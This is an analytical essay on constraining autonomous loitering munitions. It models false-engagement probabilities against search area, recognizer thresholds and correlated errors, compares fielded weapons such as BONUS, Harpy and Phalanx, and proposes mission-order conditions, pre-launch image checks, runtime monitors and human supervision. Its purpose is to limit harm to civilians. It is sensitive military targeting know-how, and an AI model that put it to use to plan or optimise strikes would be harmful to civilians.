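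In the simplest case, the munition sweeps an area once at constant speed. The area contains one real target, which doesn't move and is equally likely to be anywhere. Non-targets are scattered randomly and independently. Let m be the mean number of non-targets in the area that the recognizer would accept as targets, and p the chance that it recognizes the real target when the munition reaches it.

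After the munition has searched a share x of the area, the chance that it has not yet attacked a non-target is e^(−mx). Averaging this over all possible positions of the target gives (1 − e^(−m))/m, the chance that no non-target has used up the munition before it reaches the target. The three possible outcomes are therefore

chance of attacking the target = p(1 − e^(−m))/m,

chance of no attack = (1 − p)e^(−m),

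chance of a false engagement = 1 minus the other two.

In an invented example, p is 0.9 and there is one non-target per km². A false alarm rate of 2 percent then gives 0.02 acceptable non-targets per km², so m is 1.2 over 60 km². The table shows how the probabilities change as the area shrinks with the target still inside it, at 0.02 acceptable non-targets per km² and at ten times that density. The remaining probability in each case is the chance of no attack.

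| Area | Target attacked | False engagement | Target attacked, tenfold density | False engagement, tenfold density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km² | 52% | 45% | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| 30 km² | 68% | 27% | 15% | 85% |
| 15 km² | 78% | 15% | 29% | 71% |
| 6 km² | 85% | 6% | 52% | 45% |

At the original density, halving the area lowers the chance of a false engagement from 45 to 27 percent and makes the munition more likely to reach its target. Such a limit is hard to object to if the staff know the target is in the remaining half.

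Modest cuts in area help least when the recognizer performs worst. At ten times the density, halving the area lowers the chance only from 92.5 to 85 percent, because the recognizer would still accept so many objects that the munition would very likely attack one of them first. The area would have to shrink tenfold, to 6 km², to bring the chance back to 45 percent.

m depends only on the product of the number of objects and the false alarm rate, so a tenfold increase has the same effect whether there are ten times as many trucks or the recognizer is ten times as likely to accept each one. A tenfold increase is not extreme, judging by the infrared detector of small drones. Its ratio of false to correct detections rose as much as a hundredfold on unfamiliar images.

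In Jacques's curves for an area of 50 km², the chance of mission success begins to fall rapidly once there are more than about 0.01 false target attacks per km², or one for every two areas of that size. He stresses that the rate of false target attacks depends on the terrain and the intended target. It would be much lower for a missile launcher in the desert than for a command van near a highway intersection.

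### Adjusting the threshold instead

A commander might prefer to keep the area large and make the recognizer more cautious. Kish and colleagues study this trade-off by assuming that the detection rate p and the false alarm rate f are linked by

f = p / ((1 − c)p + c),

where c measures how well the recognizer separates targets from everything else. At c = 1 it is no better than guessing, and in their examples c is 100.

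In one example, the munition meets an average of 25 non-targets. The threshold that maximizes the chance of attacking the target gives a detection rate of 72 percent, a 54 percent chance of attacking the target and a 32 percent chance of a false engagement. If the planner allows at most a 20 percent chance of a false engagement, the best detection rate is 56 percent, and the chance of attacking the target falls only to 48 percent. But the planner can choose this threshold only if c is known, and according to Kish and colleagues, c depends on the munition's speed, altitude and viewing angle as well as on the software.

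If unfamiliar conditions reduce c from 100 to 10 while the detection rate stays at 56 percent, the false alarm rate rises from 1.3 to 11 percent. The same formulas then give a 79 percent chance of a false engagement, up from 20 percent. The planner would have to cut the area to about a ninth of its original size to get back to 20 percent.

Even when the planner has all the relevant information, there may be no acceptable threshold. Kish's 2005 doctoral dissertation, *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, describes a hypothetical commander who wants a better than 50 percent chance of attacking one target in a heavily defended area, and a less than 30 percent chance of attacking any false target. The analysts have a map of how many false targets to expect in each part of the area, and they vary the threshold accordingly during the flight.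 They still can't meet both demands, whether the vehicle carries one warhead or five.

A small enough area limits the risk of a false engagement even when the false alarm rate is unknown. A false engagement requires at least one non-target in the area, so its probability can't exceed the probability that a non-target is there. If the mean number of non-targets is 0.1, that probability is under 10 percent, even if the recognizer classifies every object as a target. At one non-target per km², this requires an area of at most 0.1 km², or a square with sides of a little over 300 meters. That is far too small for a loitering munition to be useful, but it is realistic for some artillery shells. In open desert or at sea, where objects are rarer, the area can be much larger.

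### A target outside the smaller area

All these calculations assume that the target is still inside the area after the staff shrink it. Suppose they halve the 60 km² area but choose the half at random, because they have no idea where the target is. Half the time the target is inside, and the chance of a false engagement is 27 percent. Otherwise it is outside, and the chance is 45 percent, almost the same as before the cut, because there is no real target in the area to end the munition's search.

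On average, the smaller area lowers the chance of a false engagement from 45 to 36 percent and the chance of attacking the target from 52 to 34 percent. For each attack on the target, the staff should now expect 1.06 false engagements instead of 0.85. Each flight is safer for civilians, but if headquarters keeps sending munitions until one attacks the target, it will cause more false engagements than it would with the larger area.

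The result is better when the staff have a rough idea of the target's position. Kish and colleagues consider a munition that spirals outward from a reported position, with the target most likely to be near the center. In their example, the standard deviation of the target's position is 0.5 km in each direction, there are five non-targets per km², and the search extends to 5 km. At the best fixed threshold, the munition has a 61 percent chance of attacking the target and a 39 percent chance of a false engagement. Stopping the search at 1 km would cut the area by 96 percent. According to the same formulas, it would lower the chance of a false engagement to 25 percent and the chance of attacking the target only to 57 percent.

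The area was too large for what the staff knew. When Kish and colleagues hold the chance of a false engagement to 20 percent but keep the 5 km radius and a fixed threshold, the chance of attacking the target falls to under 6 percent. If the threshold may vary during the flight, the best solution effectively turns the recognizer off beyond a certain radius. A tight boundary has the same effect, and a munition can apply it with a navigation receiver.

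When a target moves, the age of the information about its position matters. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the U.S. Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots can be anywhere within 28 km after half an hour, an area of about 2,400 km². After a quarter of an hour, the area is about 600 km². Halving the delay before the search cuts the area to a quarter without excluding the target, so it may help more than halving the time the weapon spends searching.

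### Clustered objects

The model scatters non-targets evenly, whereas real trucks cluster in depots and tractors in farmyards. Suppose that one square in ten has a depot with 12 trucks that the recognizer would accept, and the other nine have none. The mean is again 1.2 per square, but the chance of a false engagement is zero in nine squares and 55 percent in the tenth. Half the time, the munition reaches the depot before the target. The other half of the time, it reaches the target first but fails to recognize it one time in ten and flies on to the depot.

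The average over all ten squares is 5.5 percent, far below the model's 45 percent, so clustering isn't necessarily harmful. But no single square has a 5.5 percent chance. If the staff halve the tenth square, the chance stays at 55 percent when the half they keep contains the depot and falls to zero when it doesn't. Where they draw the line then matters more than how much area it removes.

### Errors that munitions share

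Headquarters may also reduce the area each munition searches by sending more munitions and dividing the area among them. Jacques describes this as the easiest way to extend the model, and it improves the chance of finding the target. In the invented example, ten munitions that each search 6 km² have an 85 percent chance of attacking the target, compared with 52 percent for one munition searching all 60 km². But the total risk to civilians more than doubles, with expected false engagements rising from 0.45 to 1.08, because nine of the munitions search areas that contain no target.

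These calculations also treat the munitions' errors as independent, although every munition of the same type runs the same software. Jacques shows how to calculate part of the effect. Suppose a recognizer accepts 5 percent of one kind of non-target, 10 percent of a second and 20 percent of a third, and these make up 60, 10 and 30 percent of the non-targets. On average it accepts 10 percent. But if one munition has accepted an object, the object probably belongs to a kind the software handles badly, so a second munition has a 14.5 percent chance of accepting it too. If the first munition rejected it, the chance is 9.5 percent.

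The correlation can be much stronger. If the software always accepts one object in ten and never accepts the other nine, the average is still 10 percent, but a second munition is certain to repeat the first one's mistake. A recognizer that has learned to treat anything under trees as a tank could behave much like this.

A second check by the same software then adds little. Jacques simulates pairs of munitions in which the second must confirm the first one's target before both attack. In a cluttered setting, this raises the chance of mission success from 20 to 49 percent, but the calculation assumes that the two munitions' errors are independent. In the example with 10 percent errors, both munitions would mistake 1 percent of non-targets for targets if their errors were independent, 1.45 percent with Jacques's three kinds of object, and 10 percent if their errors were identical. Jacques recommends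 that munitions approach from different directions and along offset paths. This should help with errors caused by the viewing angle but help little with errors caused by snow.

Shared errors also make a large number of false engagements more likely. Suppose ten munitions search ten separate areas, each with a 27 percent chance of a false engagement. If the errors are independent, the chance of six or more false engagements is about 3 percent. If they all come from a change in the ground that affects every munition, it is 27 percent. The expected number is 2.7 in both cases, and making the areas smaller doesn't make the errors independent. A short period may do harm here, because ten munitions launched within half an hour could all attack before anybody has inspected the first wreck.

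### Weapons that armies already use

The U.S. military built a weapon much like the one in the example but decided not to field it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which could search a kill box of 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy any object that matched its library of targets. Its tests were successful, but Pentagon leaders worried that the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link to an operator could have addressed this, but it would have raised costs and introduced new vulnerabilities.

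At the invented density of 0.02 acceptable non-targets per km², a search of 62 square miles (about 160 km²) would have a 73 percent chance of ending in a false engagement. The actual density for LOCAAS isn't public, but the model's result is consistent with the leaders' worry about the size of the search area.

The weapons that armies did field differ greatly in area, duration and what they detect.

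| Weapon | Area | Duration | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BONUS artillery shell | 0.032 km² for each submunition | about 4 seconds | heat and shape of vehicles |
| Harpy loitering munition | chosen by its users | up to 9 hours | radar emissions |
| Phalanx ship's gun | within about 1.5 km of the ship | seconds for each engagement | fast objects approaching the ship |
| Drones with AI guidance for the final approach, Ukraine | the last few hundred meters | seconds | a vehicle that a pilot has marked |

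**Sensor-fuzed artillery.** A BONUS shell releases submunitions that spin as they fall, scan the ground in a spiral and fire a metal slug at a vehicle. BAE Systems, one of its makers, gives a search area of 32,000 square meters and a descent speed of 45 meters per second. The slides *155 BONUS* (2002) show the search starting at a height of 175 meters, so it lasts about four seconds. The area and the time are each 1,800 to 2,000 times smaller than the loitering munition's.

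Limits this tight do keep several conditions under control. An area 200 meters across can fit inside a single field, so the staff can choose the background if they know where the shell will land. Few civilian vehicles will be inside, and a car at 60 km/h travels about 65 meters during the search. If there is an average of one non-target per km², the chance that the area contains any is about 3 percent, which limits the risk however well the recognizer performs. That figure doesn't apply to a busy road or a convoy of refugees, where many vehicles can fit into 200 meters.

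The viewing angle is also steady, because of how the sensor is mounted rather than because of any map boundary. The sensor points 30 degrees away from the axis of spin, so a submunition that falls vertically always looks down at about 60 degrees below horizontal. Engineers could test the recognizer at that angle and expect the same angle in combat. But a wooden decoy tank at the aiming point will still be there four seconds later, and neither limit stops the enemy from changing how a real tank looks. The limits also apply only to the search. If an observer reports a tank company and it drives off while the shell is in flight, the submunitions still search the area where they arrive.

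The Pentagon classifies similar weapons as semi-autonomous because a person selects the group of targets first. CNAS's example is the CBU-105, which U.S. forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This air-dropped dispenser releases 40 small warheads over a group of armored vehicles, and each warhead selects its own target. The weapon's small search area is useful mainly because someone has already found armored vehicles there.

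The Israeli Harpy works in almost the opposite way. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), describes it as a fully autonomous weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes an account of the newer Harpy NG in which it loiters for up to nine hours over an area that people have designated. That maximum is more than four times as long as the effective period in the example. Public descriptions of the weapon give no standard size for the area.

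The Harpy can tolerate loose limits because most of the conditions that cause problems for a camera don't affect its sensor. It detects radio signals, so snow, stubble and darkness make little difference, and a farm truck with no radar isn't a candidate target. Palladyne AI's product page, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, claims that it works day or night and in all weather. This is a vendor's claim, but it is plausible for this kind of sensor. In the model, m can be small over a large area because very few objects emit signals like those of an air defense radar.

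A limit of place can still exclude some civilian radars. Airports, weather services and ships all use radar, and staff can draw the area to avoid the fixed ones whose locations they know. But the limit doesn't control what is next to a military radar. If an air defense crew drives into a village during the nine hours and switches on its radar, the Harpy will still receive the signal it was built to recognize, and its sensor won't detect the people in the houses. Nine hours is also plenty of time for an enemy to set up a decoy transmitter.

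The Phalanx is a ship's close-in gun. The U.S. Navy calls it the only deployed close-in weapon that performs every step autonomously, from searching for a target to checking that it is destroyed. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *MK-15 Phalanx CIWS* gives its effective range as 1,625 yards, or about 1.5 km, so it covers a circle of about 7 km² around the ship. A missile flying at 300 meters per second travels from the edge of that circle to the ship in five seconds.

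In the open ocean, the short range and the speed of the target exclude nearly everything civilian, and radar works without daylight. But the circle moves with the ship, and in a harbor the same 7 km² may contain ferries, helicopters and part of a town. The crew's decision about when to switch on automatic mode does more than the range to keep the recognizer within its tested conditions. The range also does not keep out chaff, judging by the burst that the Jarrett's gun fired at chaff from the Missouri. The Missouri was beyond the gun's effective range but within its maximum range of 3.4 miles.

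The U.S. Navy's CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, shows that a long period of operation need not be dangerous. It sat anchored to the deep ocean floor, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at a hostile one. CNAS rates its risk of unintended engagements as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them. Limiting where the mine operated maintained the most important condition, with help from the ocean's depth and from friendly crews who obeyed their orders.

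**AI-guided drones in Ukraine.** Most of the AI-guided attack drones reported from Ukraine in 2025 left the choice of target to a pilot. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred meters even if jamming cuts the radio link. At 100 km/h, the last 500 meters take 18 seconds. The background and light change little in that time, and the software deals with little more than one object, which the pilot has already examined. The short distance does not prevent the software from switching to a similar vehicle nearby, or the pilot from marking a decoy or a civilian car.

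A drone that searches for its own targets loses most of these advantages. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, as able to find and select targets by itself. As of late 2026, neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army appears to have published the search areas, time limits or error rates of such drones. A small battery limits how long a drone can search, but it can pass many vehicles in half an hour.

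Jamming may also weaken the limit of place. A drone that cannot receive satellite signals may have to work out its position by comparing the ground below with stored images. If snow has covered the landmarks, the drone may misjudge where the boundary is while its recognizer is also misjudging the vehicles. Halving the area on the map would then not reliably halve the drone's exposure.

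## How can an order tie permission to fire to the tested conditions?

The order for the loitering munition permits attacks on armored vehicles in one 5-minute square, below a maximum altitude, from 14:00 to 16:00 on 8 August. The staff can keep these limits and add the conditions from the engineers' test report. The Department of Defense's directive allows this, since it covers environmental constraints as well as time and area.

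Suppose the engineers tested the munition's camera and recognizer with vehicles on dry grass, in dry weather, at depression angles of 30 to 45 degrees. The staff might then add the five lines below. The numbers are invented, and a real staff would take most of them from the test report.

| Added line | Who checks it, and how | What cancels the permission |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground cover:** only vehicles inside the dry-grass outlines on the map | Image analysts compare the outlines with that morning's drone images, and the munition compares each vehicle's position with the outlines | Harvest, fire, snow or shelling on the grass. A vehicle outside the outlines is off limits |
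| **Viewing angle:** 30 to 45 degrees at the last look before an attack | The munition calculates it from its height and the vehicle's position | Loss of reliable height or position data. At any other angle, the munition keeps circling |
| **Visibility:** at least 9 km, no rain, cloud base above 1,200 m | The weather officer reads instruments at 13:50 and every 30 minutes after that | A reading below the minimum, or no reading for 30 minutes |
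| **Civilians:** at most 20 civilian vehicles in the square | A drone crew counts them at 13:50 and every 30 minutes after that | A higher count, a column approaching the square, or no count for 30 minutes |
| **Training data:** newest images of enemy armor at most 90 days old | The launching unit's technical officer checks the date and software version before launch | An older date, an untested version, or reports that enemy vehicles look different |

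### Making the lines checkable

The munition can't reliably distinguish dry grass from stubble, but it can compare coordinates. The analysts therefore turn the ground-cover condition into a limit of place by outlining the areas of grass within the square, and they redraw the outlines when the ground changes. If the munition's estimate of a vehicle's position may be off by 20 meters, they have to draw each outline 20 meters inside the edge of the grass. For a field 200 meters on each side, that removes 36 percent of the area. It also removes the hedges along the edges, where crews like to hide, so the munition will find fewer tanks.

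The staff should list in the order only the exact angles tested, not the whole range between them. In Shaya's radar experiment, networks trained at 15 and 60 degrees were right 73 percent of the time at those angles, but only 57 to 58 percent at 30 and 45 degrees. If engineers had tested a recognizer only at 15 and 60 degrees, an order that permitted "15 to 60 degrees" would let it operate at angles where it was less accurate.

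Visibility is easy to misread in a similar way. Meteorologists commonly define it as the distance at which only 5 percent of the contrast remains, so a vehicle well within that distance can still lose most of its contrast. From a height of 1 km, a vehicle at a depression angle of 30 degrees is 2 km away along the line of sight. By the earlier formula for contrast, 5 km of visibility leaves just 30 percent of the contrast at 2 km. Keeping half requires 8.6 km, so the table uses a minimum of 9 km. A weather decision aid could do this calculation for the actual camera.

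The limit of 20 civilian vehicles comes from the earlier traffic example, in which 92 percent of alarms were correct with 20 civilian and five military vehicles.

For weather and civilians, the permission ends if reports stop arriving. If the drone crashes at 14:10, nobody will report the refugees who arrive at 14:25, and an order that ended only when someone reported a problem would stay in force. A munition without a radio link can't receive the cancellation, so the staff must set its clock to end the permission when the last checks expire, at 14:20. In those 20 minutes, a munition that flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip 1 km wide covers only about 55 percent of the square. The order still has a time limit, but its length now depends on how long the checks stay valid.

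The last line would keep the example's munition on the ground, because its newest training images are 153 days old. The commander could ask for a newer recognizer, have analysts compare recent photographs of enemy vehicles with the training images, or waive the line and accept the risk. Little evidence supports 90 days or any other limit. A system that tested well can fail six months into operational use, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, but enemy crews can put a metal shell over a tank much faster than that. The age of the images is a proxy for how much the vehicles have changed, so comparing photographs is better when recent ones are available.

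### Checking recent images before launch

The five lines cover only conditions that somebody thought to write down. To find other differences, the staff can try the recognizer on recent images from the square before they let it choose targets there.

Software can turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists, and then measure how far each new image is from the nearest image in the test set. Suppose engineers set a distance that 95 percent of ordinary test images fall within. If 100 new images come from the same conditions, about 5 should lie beyond that distance, and ten or more should do so in only 3 percent of samples of that size. If 40 do, something about the area is different, though the measurement may not identify what.

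The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, suggests measuring how closely a test set represents the actual operational environment. This measurement isn't an error rate, because the recognizer can classify an unusual image correctly or an ordinary one incorrectly. CNAS (2025) also warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance.

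So people also have to label a sample. Two analysts might each label the same 100 vehicles without seeing the recognizer's output, settle their disagreements, and count its errors. The images should come from the kind of camera the munition carries, at the permitted angles, and the software must be the version the munition will use.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound,

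p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent cases, no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A recognizer that makes no errors on 30 vehicles could therefore still be wrong about one vehicle in ten. One error in 100 cases raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3 to 4.7 percent.

Whether 3 percent is good enough depends on the mix of military and civilian vehicles. Suppose the 100 cases were all civilian vehicles, so the bound applies to the false alarm rate, and the recognizer detects 90 percent of military vehicles. With 20 military and 20 civilian vehicles in the square, at least 97 percent of alarms should be correct. With 5 military and 500 civilian vehicles, as few as 23 percent of alarms could be correct. The same clean sample would support a launch in the first case but not in the second.

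The sample provides much less evidence about tanks, because a drone will seldom photograph 100 of them. If it finds four and the recognizer detects all four, the true detection rate could still be as low as 47 percent. The commander then has decent evidence that the munition will not attack farm trucks, but very little about whether it will detect enemy tanks.

The bounds also require independent cases. Thirty photographs of the same six trucks are closer to six cases than to 30, and with six the upper bound is 39 percent. The staff also cannot keep checking squares until the recognizer passes in one. A recognizer with a true error rate of 10 percent has only a 4 percent chance of passing a 30-vehicle check, but if the staff check ten squares, its chance of passing in at least one is 35 percent.

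An average can hide a type of vehicle that the recognizer often misidentifies. In Shaya's experiment with gaps in the training data, networks were trained on most vehicle models at 15 and 45 degrees but on ten models only at 15. At 45 degrees, they identified 81 percent of the vehicles they had been trained on at both angles and 29 percent of the others. With 90 vehicles from the first group and 10 from the second, overall accuracy at 45 degrees would be 76 percent, so the analysts should count errors separately for each type.

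Finally, the labels can be wrong. If a wooden decoy fools both the analysts and the recognizer, the check counts it as a correct detection.

### Software that flags unfamiliar inputs

Conditions can change after the images are taken, so the munition needs a check in flight as well. Engineers can add a second program, a monitor, that compares each new image with the training and test images and blocks an attack if the difference is too large. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a general version, in which the monitor switches to a simpler and more dependable model when the learned model may be unreliable. Instead of switching models, a loitering munition can simply not attack.

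In the earlier example, four in five vehicles were familiar. The recognizer classified 95 percent of those correctly and 40 percent of the others, for 84 percent overall. If a hypothetical monitor flagged 80 percent of the unfamiliar vehicles and mistakenly flagged 5 percent of the familiar ones, 92 percent of the classifications it let through would be correct, assuming the unfamiliar vehicles it missed were no harder to classify than those it flagged.

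After a night of snow, every vehicle is unfamiliar to the recognizer. The monitor still blocks 80 percent of them, but the recognizer correctly identifies only 40 percent of the rest. A munition that keeps searching will eventually find one that the monitor doesn't block, so the monitor may only delay a false engagement.

The munition can do better by counting the monitor's flags. Suppose it must examine ten vehicles before it may attack any, and it loses permission to attack if the monitor flags three or more. This would happen almost every time in the snow, but only about 1 percent of the time, by chance, in familiar conditions. These figures assume that the monitor's mistakes are independent, and they are unreliable if it has learned to treat snow as familiar. The rule also delays attacks, and it would prevent them entirely in a square with only four vehicles.

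No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often such monitors miss a shift when they check a weapon's target recognizer, so the 80 percent could be far too high or too low. Shaya's experiment doesn't measure that rate, because its networks had to pick one of the known vehicles and had no option to answer "unknown". It does show why developers have to build that option in. A monitor also shouldn't rely on the recognizer's confidence, which stayed high in the Air Force test even though most of the answers were wrong.

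The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) requires testers to verify that a monitor can detect in real time when the model is dependable. Engineers would have to test the monitor on images from conditions they deliberately left out of its training, such as snow, and publish the share it fails to flag. Even then, the weapon might encounter a condition they didn't think of. According to the guidebook, working out the boundary of safe operation in many dimensions and checking it in flight is a significant challenge. Monitors also need computing power, which is limited on a small munition.

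### A person who can call it off

A person watching the video feed may notice things that nobody programmed a monitor to detect, such as children beside a tractor. If that person can only stop an attack, the munition is still an autonomous weapon under the directive, which calls it "operator-supervised". If the person must choose each target, the munition is semi-autonomous, and the recognizer's errors matter less.

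An observer can stop an attack only if there is enough time. A munition diving from a height of 1 km at 45 degrees and 200 km/h hits the target after about 25 seconds. If the video arrives two seconds late, the observer needs ten seconds to recognize a bus and three more to react, and the command takes two seconds to arrive, there are eight seconds to spare. An observer watching four other feeds may not look at the right one in time.

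According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, testers should measure such delays and check that human monitoring still works when people are overworked, tired or bored. Boredom is a particular danger here because an observer may watch empty grass for an hour before the weapon dives. The guidebook also notes that some people trust machines too much and others too little. An observer who has seen the recognizer correctly identify 50 tanks may not question it when it mistakes a tractor for another tank.

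Jamming can cut the observer's link to the munition, so the order should state what the munition must do if the link fails. If the commander included the observer because the other checks were weak, the munition should stop attacking at that point.

### What test and assurance guidance asks for

Published US guidance supports most of these steps, although it addresses testers and program managers more than the officers who write orders. The Department of Defense's manual requires model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do, where its limits lie and how well it performed. It also calls for tests of whether users can predict what a system will do when it leaves its expected performance envelope. Once a system is in the field, testers must help detect changes in the data promptly and support measures such as automatic alerts or shutdowns. The directive requires senior officials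 to verify, before a system is fielded, that commanders have training and doctrine to help them understand the limits of its autonomy.

Testers also have to find those limits. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, from DAU, the Pentagon's training school for acquisition staff, advises testers to push a system at least to the limits of its planned missions and sometimes beyond. But weather, terrain, clutter and threats can easily combine in billions or trillions of ways, the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook estimates, so testers can try only a tiny fraction. For most machines, they could calculate what happens between the conditions they tested. But learned software can react chaotically to small changes in its input, and the Department of Defense's test office says no underlying theory predicts its behavior between test points.

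The autonomy guidebook recommends certifying a system for a few specific tasks first and adding others as evidence accumulates. For the loitering munition, the first certificate might cover tanks on dry grass in daylight, and a later one might add stubble or snow. An officer could copy the conditions from the certificate into the order.

British guidance is similar. The main directive is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. Teams must show how a system performs at boundary conditions and in unusual cases, and keep it within its operational design domain, according to Whittaker in *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*. CSIS reports that they must also monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" and renew their assurance when a model changes. The directive also requires staff who understand a system's behavior and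 limitations, according to *Principles into Practice*, a training tool on military ethics. Newer guidance for suppliers adds system cards, which are meant to be the single authoritative record of a system's risks and environment, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

"An appropriate rate" could mean every mission or every year, and CSIS notes that the requirements have not yet led to concrete terms in contracts. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the practical difficulties of applying the directive in a June 2026 report, which Pulse Augur lists. Under the guidance on both sides of the Atlantic, engineers should know and record a system's limits, but the guidance doesn't connect that record to the order for a particular mission. The table above is one way to connect them.

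### How driverless taxis do it

Civilian regulators already write permissions of this kind. In June 2022, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for rides in driverless taxis on selected streets of San Francisco, between 22:00 and 06:00 and at no more than 30 miles per hour. The taxis could not operate on highways, in heavy rain, fog or smoke, or in hail, sleet or snow. The permission limited weather and road type separately from the mapped area, even though all the streets were in one city.

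Cruise had an easier task than an army. Its cars had driven the same streets for years, so its engineers could collect images of almost every corner in most kinds of weather. A car that met fog could usually pull over and wait, and few people in San Francisco were trying to fool the cars with decoys. An army often cannot drive through the enemy's square beforehand, so it has reason to check the conditions more carefully.

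Permits like this also do not cover some dangers. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits. Obeying the limits on fog and streets could not have prevented the accident, because it did not depend on either.

### Longer orders, secrecy and time

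Commanders have good reason to want short orders, because adding five lines gives people under pressure more to forget. At Nasiriyah, an officer under fire broke even a simple standing rule.

Pilots and artillery crews need only the square, the altitudes and the times to stay out of each other's way. Only the unit that launches the munition and the people who check the conditions need to know about details like dry grass, so the extra lines can go in that unit's mission order. This also avoids the rigid message format used for kill boxes. Engineers could print the standard limits on a card for each software version, and the order would then only have to cite the card and list any changes. The munition can enforce the angles and outlines by itself.

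Making the lines both short and accurate is harder. An aircraft's limits fit into a few ranges of altitude, speed and weather. A learned model's weak spots may be scattered throughout the conditions in which it otherwise works, and the Department of Defense's AI guidebook acknowledges that they are difficult to describe concisely to operators. Engineers would have to choose a simple range that excludes every weak spot they know of, which would also exclude many conditions in which the recognizer works well. Commanders would have to forgo some useful attacks, and the autonomy guidebook lists failing to use a system where it would be effective as one of the risks of unclear limits.

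The staff can't observe every condition that matters. They can count vehicles on an open road but not in a barn, and they may not know whether a tank is a wooden decoy. An order can't make such a condition observable, but it can require the commander to choose another square, add an observer, or launch anyway and record why. If the order sets only an area and a period, the commander can launch without anyone noticing that the condition is unchecked.

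The lines might also help an enemy who gets hold of them. If he learns that the munition attacks only on dry grass, he can park his tanks in the woods. Limiting distribution and citing a card by number would reduce this risk, but a munition that crashes intact may still have the outlines in its memory. Public sources don't show how often armies have lost such information or how much harm this did. The enemy could also learn much of it by watching which vehicles the munitions attack, and keeping the limits from the army's own staff would not prevent that.

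The target may leave during the extra checks. If two analysts work in parallel and each labels all 100 vehicles at 30 seconds per vehicle, labeling alone takes 50 minutes, and a tank company moving at 20 km/h can be almost 17 km away by then. The staff could label images each morning for all the squares they expect to use and repeat only the quick checks before launch. The morning's result would stay valid until something like rain, harvest or shelling changed the ground.

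Missed attacks may be a bigger problem than the delay. If each of the five lines independently holds on 90 percent of missions, all five hold on only 59 percent, so the staff would cancel about four missions in ten. The directive explicitly does not require commanders to minimize risk by never engaging targets. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun may reasonably accept a condition outside the tested range, provided he knows which condition it is and what could be inside the square.

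### When area and time may be enough

For some weapons, the lines added to the order would do little good. A ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile and can't label 100 images first. A BONUS shell searches so small an area that the lines would rarely matter in open country. The lines on ground cover and visibility would have little relevance to the Harpy, which homes in on radar signals.

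There is also a case for leaving a line out of the order when nobody has evidence for its number. A 90-day limit on the age of training data can make an order look careful even if the enemy's tanks changed last week, and staff who see five satisfied lines may trust the recognizer more than they should. Limiting an attack to a small area and a short period at least doesn't suggest that anyone has checked the software.

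A commander can justify limiting the weapon only by area and time if he can show that the area will contain almost nothing it could wrongly attack, however badly its recognizer works. In open desert, a recent drone flight might be enough to show this. He couldn't show it for a 61 km² square with a highway through it, where 500 civilian vehicles may pass in two hours.
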